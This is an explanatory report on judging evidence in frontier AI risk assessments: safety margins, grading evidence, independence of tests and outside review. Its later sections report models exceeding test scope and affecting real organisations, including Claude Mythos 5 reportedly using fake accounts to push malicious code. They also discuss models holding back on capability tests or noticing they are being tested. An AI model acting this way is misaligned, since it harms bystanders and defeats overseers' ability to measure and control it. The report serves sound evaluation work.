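A safety margin is the distance between a measured result and the level at which the risk would be unacceptable. For entry A, the developer could divide its 50% threshold by the factor of improvement it wants to guard against. If it expects later methods to raise the score by half, the working limit is 33%, or 13 tasks. If it wants to guard against a doubling, the limit is 25%, or 10 tasks. The model completed 12 tasks, which is within the first limit but over the second.

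Entry B needs different handling because doubling zero still gives zero. The developer should start from the upper limit of 5%, which becomes 7.5% or 10% after the same gains, and compare those figures with a threshold. Entry B has no threshold, which is a common gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. The review also says that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, but a margin is of little use if the threshold itself is undefined.

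Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a margin for every systemic risk. It has to be appropriate to the risk and take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
- the safeguards, which people might get around or switch off.

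The gain factors for entry A cover only the second area and part of the first. The Code gives no numbers. Under Measure 7.2, the developer has to explain its margins in the Model Report and describe the foreseeable conditions in which its reasoning would no longer hold.

Some developers use margins of time or computing power because they can't run evaluations constantly while they train a model. Shah and colleagues describe "safety buffers" measured in months or in "effective compute", which is roughly computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. The developer chooses a test score that it thinks a model would reach well before the dangerous threshold, so that it should still have time to prepare safeguards when a model reaches that score. A six-month buffer would be of little use if the model improved faster than expected, so the developer has to forecast progress as well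 as elicitation gains.

OpenAI has sometimes applied a more cautious rule, treating a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after a few days of strong results in internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its top cyber level, "Critical". This level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, monitored all uses of the model as an agent, and increased testing of its safeguards. The announcement gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra was to the threshold or what margin OpenAI applied.

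### Is any margin arbitrary?

In entry A, the result depends on whether 1.5 or 2 is used. A sceptic could say that this choice is a guess, and that a developer can pick whichever number lets it release the model.

Leaving out the margin amounts to assuming a gain factor of exactly 1. This is one of the hardest values to defend, because it means that nobody will ever get more out of the model than the testers did with one attempt per task.

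The developer can also narrow the range by testing with the resources the attacker would have. For entry A, the testers should allow retries and use a downloadable agent before they set a margin. The margin can then be smaller, because it has to cover only what attackers gain later. This works less well when there are many attackers, because a single skilled person can find a better method and publish it, and low-skilled attackers can then use it too.

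Another reply is to use the record of past underestimates. The developer can rerun the 40 tasks on its older models with current methods and compare the results with the scores it recorded at release. If scores typically rose by half and one doubled, the factors of 1.5 and 2 would have a basis that an outsider could check, and the developer would have to explain why it chose the typical case over the worst one. But the record covers only a few models, and the next one may respond differently. It also includes only the methods that people have found so far, so it is itself a lower bound.

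These replies make the margin less arbitrary, but they don't produce a single correct number or justify making it as wide as possible. A developer that guarded against a twentyfold gain would set entry A's limit at 2.5%, which is one task out of 40. Almost any capable model would fail, so the test would no longer help with decisions. When a result falls between two reasonable limits, as 12 does here, more testing will usually be more useful than arguing about the margin. Five attempts per task would be a good start.

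### What a lower bound can support

A lower bound gives good support for the conclusion that a risk needs safeguards. If the model had solved 24 of the 40 tasks, it would have crossed the threshold, and further elicitation could not change that. The developer would only need to check that the successes were real and not the result of, for example, answers in the training data or a bug in the scoring program.

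It is much harder to conclude that a model is safe without safeguards. The developer has to show that no available method would get much better results from the model, that the model cooperated, and that the test tasks are no harder than the real-world tasks they represent. If any of these is false, a low score may be very weak evidence of safety.

Lower bounds also make comparisons between models less reliable. If one model can solve at least 30% of the tasks and another at least 25%, the second may still be more capable, because its testers may have tried less hard. This affects a provision in the Code that reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Under the Code, developers are to allow a safety margin wide enough to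 cover measurement errors and missing information. They should also use the same elicitation for both models.

A developer can avoid relying on an upper bound on capability by arguing that its safeguards would hold even if the model were more capable than the tests showed. Shah and colleagues distinguish these two arguments. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model can't cause the harm. In a "red teamed" case, it argues that its safeguards have been attacked and are good enough. The developer could make the second argument for Entry A if it had evidence about its classifier and monitoring, but it doesn't yet.

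In the meantime, the developer can correct the claims so that they report the test results without stating that the model lacks a capability. Entry A's should read: "With one attempt per task and standard tools, the helpful-only model solved 12 of 40 tasks; doubling that score would put it over the threshold." Entry B's should read: "The model failed all 60 attempts at the proxy task, so its success rate with this elicitation is probably below 5% per attempt."

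## Grading how strong each piece of evidence is

The corrected claims for entries A and B describe what happened in two tests. Someone deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how much those tests show about a real break-in or attempt to misuse biology. The developer can record this as a grade. The grade applies to the link between a result and a claim, not to the test, because the same result can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

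### What makes evidence strong

Six questions cover most of it:

- Does the test measure the right step of the scenario?
- How hard did the testers push the model?
- How many trials did they run?
- How close was the setting to real use?
- Could someone else repeat the test?
- Did the testers report enough for others to check it?

Even a demanding test may cover only part of a scenario. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete both ranges in one round of testing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model starts with access to the network, so this kind of result would mostly be evidence about step 4 of entry A, where the attacker moves through the network and steals data. It would be much weaker evidence about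 whether a model can find a weakness and get into the network.

Limits on a model's effort can matter as much. When the Institute estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can usually complete, it caps the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model may use. Its researchers said that without the cap, models would succeed so often that the estimates would be unreliable.

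The number of trials determines how much of a result could be luck. If entry A's 40 tasks are a fair sample of similar tasks, 12 successes are consistent with a true single-attempt success rate of about 18% to 45%, which is below the 50% threshold. With 3 successes in 10 tasks, the range would be about 11% to 60%, so the developer couldn't tell whether the model was above or below the threshold.

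Tests also tend to be tidier than real work. In November 2026, OpenAI released a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that benchmarks built from charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day.

Repeating a test is worthwhile because the second result is often different. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. Different settings probably explain many of these gaps, but readers can check this only if the testers published their settings.

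### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model knows the material, perhaps better than experts | That anyone could act on the answers |
| Agent tasks | The model can do the work itself in a practice environment | That it would succeed against defenders or in a physical laboratory |
| Expert red-teaming | A particular failure exists, and how to cause it | That no other failures exist |
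| Controlled trial with people | Whether access to the model changes what people achieve | What more skilled people or later models would achieve |
| Staff survey | What people notice in daily use, including effects that no test covers | How large the effect is |
| Incident record | Someone has really used a model this way | How often it happens |

Agent tasks add complications. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, mentions the agent's reliability, the design of its scaffold and the set-up of the sandbox (the sealed environment in which it runs). An agent may fail because it lacks the ability or because the sandbox blocked a tool it needed.

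In biology, question sets and controlled trials have given very different impressions. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with biological content filtering turned off. These versions beat every expert score on its question sets and did well on its agent tasks, although SecureBio called the agent results less conclusive.

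Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers running. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

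The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. It is therefore unclear whether AI helped somewhat, but a very large average effect is unlikely.

The trial was careful in that the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the judges didn't know which group had produced each sample. The researchers had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since more skilled users or better tools could do more with the same models.

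The models' own mistakes were part of the problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, while 2026 models were more accurate. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore give a different result.

Other studies of this type have been much smaller. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) measured how much AI agents helped people reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. It had five participants, all co-authors of the study, and they knew when they were using AI. Labelling a study a "controlled trial" in a register entry is therefore not enough to justify a high grade.

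Staff surveys depend on people's ability to judge how much a model helps them, which the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Experts' predictions were also wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 12% of people finishing without AI and 27% with it. Surveys can still reveal effects that nobody thought to test, but they are less useful for measuring those effects.

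Incident records have the opposite strength, because they involve real people with real aims. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes cases from a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. One concerned a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali, and another, guidance software for weapons in Yemen. One such case refutes a claim that nobody would use a model this way. An empty record is weak evidence of safety, since the developer may not have noticed misuse.

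### BenchRisk and the weaknesses of benchmarks

When a link cites a public benchmark, the developer may not have to assess it from scratch. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) scores 26 popular benchmarks on how well their makers guarded against users drawing wrong conclusions. Its method, BenchRisk, adapts the risk-management process of NIST, the US standards agency.

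They worked through the benchmarks' public documentation and collected 57 failure modes, which are ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 mitigations that benchmark makers could adopt. They sorted the failure modes into five dimensions: correctness, consistency, comprehensiveness (how well the questions cover the stated subject), intelligibility (whether users understand the result) and longevity (whether the scores keep their meaning over time).

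Experts gave each failure mode a severity *s* between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, so a benchmark earns nothing until its makers do something about the problem. Each mitigation *m* that they adopt removes a fraction *a* of the severity, a fraction *b* of the likelihood, or both. The credit for that failure mode is the risk removed:

$$s - s\prod_{m}(1-a_m)(1-b_m)$$

Two mitigations that each halve the likelihood leave a quarter of it. BenchRisk adds up the credits in each dimension and rescales the total so that 0 means the makers have mitigated none of the known risk and 100 means all of it.

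For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts testing on demand, which cuts the likelihood of this failure by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of working out what a pronoun refers to, has no such restriction and earns no points.

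These are six of the 26 results:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| Wordcraft | 8 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 21 | 13 |

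AILuminate has the highest mean and Wordcraft the lowest. All 26 benchmarks carry significant risk in at least one dimension. Longevity is the most common weakness, and 24 benchmarks score 28 or less on it. Academics usually publish their benchmark questions so that others can repeat the test, but developers can then train on them, deliberately or by accident. AILuminate and ARC-AGI-Private did better by keeping material secret. Two of the six grading questions therefore conflict, because secrecy protects a benchmark from training but makes the test harder for outsiders to repeat.

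Comprehensiveness was also poor. For 16 benchmarks, the makers had done nothing about a task definition too broad for the questions to cover.

The scores depend heavily on judgement. When five of the researchers scored one benchmark separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Their kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the team had also worked on AILuminate, and the list of failure modes began with problems found in its predecessor. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favours the benchmarks they studied early. Their evidence that high longevity scores predict slower saturation comes from seven benchmarks, which they consider too few for a conclusion.

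A developer can still use the scores as a list of doubts to address. If a link cites a benchmark with a longevity score of 5, the link's owner should explain why the model is unlikely to have seen the questions. A high score would not make the benchmark relevant to the risk. For example, AILuminate's score of 74 does not make it evidence about whether a model can break into a company's network.

### STREAM and what developers report

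Outsiders can learn little from a sound benchmark if the developer doesn't describe how it ran the test. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. They fall into six groups: relevance to the threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, comparison baselines, and interpretation. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting its minimum. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

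The information has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human expert scores but the model report leaves them out, the report fails those criteria.

One of the standard's example answers shows how to state in advance what a score will mean. In it, a developer registers that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, on a multiple-choice laboratory test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has this ability, because real laboratory work is harder than multiple choice.

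Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers had helped to write the standard. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The best-documented test in each report met fewer criteria, even counting partial passes: 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

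These omissions can change how a reader sees a model. The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on the harder version, which requires picking every correct answer. o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Anyone relying on the report would have concluded that o3 had made no progress on that test.

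The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

The audit covers only three reports from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published more than most. Later and broader counts are less encouraging. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their June 2026 collection lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need. Where a developer and an outside group had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries gave none of these settings and the outside groups' entries gave about 17%. Some settings may be missing because the leaderboards and databases that supplied the results left them out. But *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*,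 by Campsie, Hall and wisdom, found in September 2026 that companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings.

Many models have no published safety result to grade. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which could match safety results to 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. Nine of the models had a result by launch. The developers may have run other tests privately.

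### A four-level scale

A developer could grade each link by asking how easily the known weaknesses could overturn the claim:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | The remaining doubts are too small to overturn the claim |
| Moderate | There is a known weakness, but it probably wouldn't overturn the claim |
| Weak | At least one known weakness could easily overturn the claim |
| None | The evidence doesn't bear on the step, or the record is too thin to tell |

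Each grade needs a written reason that names the evidence's most serious weakness and what would fix it. If nobody has written a reason, the grade should be None, because otherwise people will fill in the grades from memory just before a release.

The 40 hacking tasks in entry A earn two grades because they bear on two claims:

- "The model cannot reliably find and use a weakness in a small company's network": Weak. The model had one attempt per task, and retries alone could overturn the claim. The fix is to allow five.
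- "The model can find and use some weaknesses without help": Moderate. The model solved 12 tasks, but nobody has compared them with the weaknesses in real company networks.

The claim in entry B is that the model would give a person with basic science training little help with a known biological agent. The evidence, 0 successes in 60 attempts at a harmless proxy task, is graded Weak because nobody has shown that success at the proxy task predicts useful help with the real one, and the test didn't include a person. A small trial with beginners doing the proxy task would be a first step toward stronger evidence.

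### The case against grades

Grades can hide disagreement. Three reviewers might settle on Moderate after one argued for Strong and another for Weak, and a reader would see only the compromise. This is a realistic worry, since the BenchRisk raters often disagreed even with detailed definitions, and Reed and colleagues had to settle a few judgements by majority vote. Reuel and colleagues avoid the problem by showing readers which information is missing instead of giving letter grades.

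A list of gaps is more informative than a grade for someone studying one link, but a developer with a hundred links also needs some kind of ranking to decide which to repair first. The developer can keep disagreement among reviewers visible by having them grade separately before they talk, then recording the range next to the agreed grade. This fits on one line, as in "Moderate (one reviewer: Weak, because of the undefended computers)".

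Grades only put evidence in order, so people who treat them as numbers and average a Strong and a Weak into a Moderate would get a meaningless result. The evidence levels in *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, also only put evidence in order and are not probabilities that a rating is correct.

A more serious problem is that a well-run test of the wrong thing can earn a high grade. Suppose the invented developer cites the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues under entry B. A reviewer impressed by its random assignment and blinded judging might grade the link Strong. But the participants used other companies' models from mid-2025, and the developer is about to release its own model in late 2026.

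The solution is to grade quality and relevance separately. AgentStripes similarly rates a safety mechanism separately from the evidence for it, so a strong mechanism known only from its documentation gets a high rating and a low evidence level. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, gives each study one grade for how directly it bears on those systems and another for the kind of outcome it measured.

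The link's overall grade should then be the lower of the two. An average would let excellent methods make up for irrelevance, much as WinoGrande's mean of 51 conceals a longevity score of 4. For the claims that the model gives little help, the results are:

| Evidence | Quality | Relevance | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A: 12 of 40 tasks | Weak: one attempt per task | Moderate: the tasks involve finding and using a flaw, but on practice computers | Weak |
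| Entry B: 0 of 60 attempts | Moderate: enough attempts to put the success rate below about 5% with this elicitation | Weak: nobody has tied the proxy task to the real one | Weak |
| Entry B: the laboratory trial | Moderate: careful methods, but very few people finished | Weak: different, older models | Weak |

All three links are Weak, but they need different improvements. More attempts would strengthen the evidence for entry A but do almost nothing for entry B, where the developer needs a reason to believe that the proxy task is a valid substitute for the dangerous one.

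Even with separate grades, two reviewers can agree on every fact about the 60 attempts and still disagree about whether the proxy task is close enough to the real one. Testing this directly would mean comparing the model's help on the proxy with its help on the real agent, which no responsible developer would do in full. The relevance grade in entry B may therefore stay Weak however many more attempts the developer runs.

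## Judging whether pieces of evidence are independent

A grade describes one piece of evidence, but most risk entries have several. Two results that agree look more convincing than one, and how much more depends on whether they are independent. "Independent" can mean that the people who produced a result don't work for the developer, or that two results are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

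A result can be independent in its methods but not in who produced it, or the reverse. If an outside laboratory reran entry A's 40 tasks with the developer's own software and one attempt per task, its staff would have no stake in the release but would probably miss whatever the developer missed. Two teams inside the company using different tasks and tools would be less likely to make the same technical mistake, but both would work for a company that wants to release the model.

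### How much a second result adds

Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability (odds of 1 to 1). The model then fails a test for that ability. A model without the ability always fails this test, while a model with it fails 25% of the time because testers don't always bring it out. Failure is therefore four times as likely if the ability is absent, so the odds that the model lacks it rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

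The model then fails a second test that is just as good. If the two tests miss the ability for unrelated reasons, a model that has the ability would fail both only one time in 16 (25% × 25%). The odds that the model lacks the ability rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

Now suppose that both tests use the same program to let the model run commands, and that faults in this program are the only reason either test misses the ability. The second test then misses it whenever the first does. A model with the ability fails both tests 25% of the time, so the second test leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

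Most real pairs of tests fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the chance that a shared flaw makes every test miss the ability, and let *m* be the chance that a test misses it for its own reasons when the shared flaw is absent. Starting from even odds, the odds that the ability is absent after *n* failed tests are

$$\frac{1}{c+(1-c)\,m^{n}} \text{ to } 1$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes two tests both miss an ability, and that otherwise each test independently misses it one time in six. Each test alone then misses the ability 25% of the time. If a model without the ability always fails, and the odds start even, two failures give odds of only 8 to 1 that the ability is absent, compared with 16 to 1 if the tests were independent.

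| Failed tests | No shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw | Every miss has the same cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 4 to 1 (80%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| 2 | 16 to 1 (94%) | 8 to 1 (89%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 (99.9%) | 10 to 1 (91%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |

With a 10% chance of a shared flaw, the odds cannot exceed 10 to 1, however many tests the model fails. Going from two tests to five raises them a little, and going from five to fifty barely raises them. The developer would do better to look for the flaw or run a test that doesn't have it.

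Nobody knows these numbers for a real test. A developer could estimate how often its tests miss an ability by running them on models whose abilities researchers have deliberately hidden. The chance that the tests share a flaw is even harder to estimate, but a rough guess is still useful, because treating the results as independent means assuming that chance is zero.

### Listing shared assumptions

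The developer can look for shared flaws in five steps:

1. For each result, write down what could have made it misleading. Usual candidates are the test set, the model version, the elicitation, the person or model that graded the answers, the assumption that ties the test to the real harm, and the assumption that the model cooperated.
2. Put the results and the assumptions in a grid and mark which results depend on which assumptions.
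3. For each shared assumption, ask whether its failure would push the results in the same direction. Two tests from the same week share a date, but that will rarely mislead anyone.
4. Put results that would fail together into one group, and count the group once, at the weight of its best member.
5. Write the shared assumption into the entry with any evidence for it, and choose the next test so that it doesn't rely on that assumption.

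Suppose the developer is considering two new tests to strengthen entry A. In the first, a contractor would write 30 new tasks and run each one once with the developer's software. In the second, a group of beginners would try to break into a practice network with the model's help, using any tools they liked.

| Assumption | 40 in-house tasks | 30 contractor tasks | Beginners' trial |
|---|---|---|---|
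| One attempt shows what the model can do | Yes | Yes | No |
| The developer's software brings out its full ability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Practice computers are no harder to break into than real ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model cooperated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two sets of tasks depend on the same four assumptions, so they count as one piece of evidence. The trial depends on only two of those assumptions, so it would add substantial evidence. If each set of tasks alone gave odds of 4 to 1, the two together would give 16 to 1 if they were independent. But a model that was holding back would fail both sets, and a 10% chance of that reduces the combined odds to 8 to 1.

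Counting a group of related results once is crude because it ignores what the later results add. The contractor's new tasks would guard against the possibility that the first 40 were unusually hard, but they get no extra weight. For a claim that a model is safe, giving evidence too little weight is probably a better mistake than giving it too much. The developer can add a note about what the second result ruled out.

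### One premise under many claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses two lines of evidence that look separate but depend partly on the same claim. The report makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims that its developer doesn't want. The first is that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which roughly means that they probably couldn't do much harm without the company noticing. Much of the rest depends on this claim. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones, and in both cases it reasons partly from bad behaviour that it looked for and didn't see. This supports the conclusion only if Anthropic would have seen the behaviour, so both lines of evidence lose much of their force if the first claim is false.

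Anthropic argues for that claim separately and lists the possibility that it is wrong first among the section's limitations. This is good practice because it shows critics which premise to attack. Readers still should not count the later claims as several independent reasons for confidence.

Sometimes the shared flaw is discovered only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. One partner had built all the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The four incidents are nearly a single piece of evidence about how well the company isolates its tests, because fixing one fault would have prevented them all. They also aren't independent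 observations of how the models behave, because every model had received the same false description of its surroundings.

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others and found none of similar or worse severity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The model under review and the reviewer could both tend to overlook the same kind of bad behaviour. People, or another company's model, would be less likely to miss the same behaviour if they checked a sample.

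Another incident shows that independent teams can still rely on the same evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analyses tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute published its own report at the same time. Each team could catch the other misreading those nine runs, but the second analysis added no new runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both teams found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were in a test. If the newer models did notice, every test they passed may have the same flaw.

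### Four ways to involve outsiders

Outsiders can do anything from nothing at all to building a whole case themselves:

| Form | What outsiders do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own test | Nothing | Entry A's 40 tasks |
| Outside test | Test the model and report the result | The UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs |
| Outside criticism | Judge whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
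| Independent case | Choose the question, gather evidence and reach their own conclusion | METR's assessment of four companies |

An outside test may find an ability that the developer missed, but the developer still decides what the result means for the risk. A critic can challenge that decision. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found the evidence inadequate to support a conclusion about automated research, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. In a risk register, the rating would stay the same, but the evidence linked to it would have to change.

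Companies can also ask their own staff to criticise a case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of harmful autonomous action by the company's models was very low, and Anthropic published one review of it by its own staff and another by METR. Staff know the systems well, but they may share the assumptions of the people who wrote the case.

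A critic starts from the developer's question and may not notice what the developer left out. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose its own question, which was whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard they would be to stop. METR ran its own tests but relied on the companies for information about how they used and monitored their models. Even an independently built case can therefore share some of the developer's errors.

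### How much access outsiders get

The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying exactly what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators ask questions and read the output | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
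| AL2 | Grey-box: they can also train the model on their own data and see some internal signals | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its tests | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: they can see and change the model's internal states | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The match is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

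Evaluators' access to the model affects how much an outside result adds. At AL1, evaluators see only behaviour, and Mahran proved that behaviour alone can't establish that a model cooperated. Even an outside AL1 test therefore relies on the same assumption as the developer's own tests, that the model cooperated. Evaluators with AL2 access can train the model further, which has recovered hidden abilities in experiments.

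Limited time can also make outside evaluations less independent. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, well short of the Code's 20 business days. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, so they rely on public benchmarks and existing tools, many of which the developer has probably used too.

More access has drawbacks. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. A long evaluation may also cover a different version of the model from the one the developer releases. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the security risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which files.

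Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is similarly safe or safer compared with an earlier one, or if they searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty. The appendix is mainly about who does the testing, so a signatory could probably satisfy it with outside tests that share many of the signatory's own assumptions.

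In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade a whole audit rather than only access to a model. The four levels run from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

### What the terms of a review allow it to prove

METR publishes the terms of its reviews, and those terms varied widely in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's case about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions, and METR also judged the redactions. But for the February report's section on automated research, METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence it relied on.

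Three later reviews covered Anthropic alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) together, and both drew on much more material.

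| Work | What METR saw | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company assessment | Internal models and non-public information | Redact its own information, or leave without anyone announcing it | METR flagged only redactions it thought highly relevant |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal report only | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
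| Automated research review, November | The private report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Research speed-up, November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto over publication can weaken the evidence from published reviews even when the reviews are honest. Suppose a sound safety case gets a favourable review 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. A single favourable review is then four times as likely for a sound case as for a weak one. If the company quietly commissioned three reviews and published only a favourable one, a weak case would get at least one favourable review about 49% of the time, compared with 99% for a sound case. The published review would then be only about twice as likely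 for a sound case. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but readers can rule it out only if evaluators may disclose every review they start. Letting companies leave the four-company assessment silently has the same effect, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

Redactions can also make independence hard to judge. Anthropic said it removed material from the speed-up assessment because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing evidence, but readers can't check how it got from that evidence to its conclusions. They also can't fill in the grid of shared assumptions, so they don't know how many of METR's reasons depend on the same internal data as Anthropic's own report. A register should therefore record the result as METR's judgement on evidence that outsiders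 can't see.

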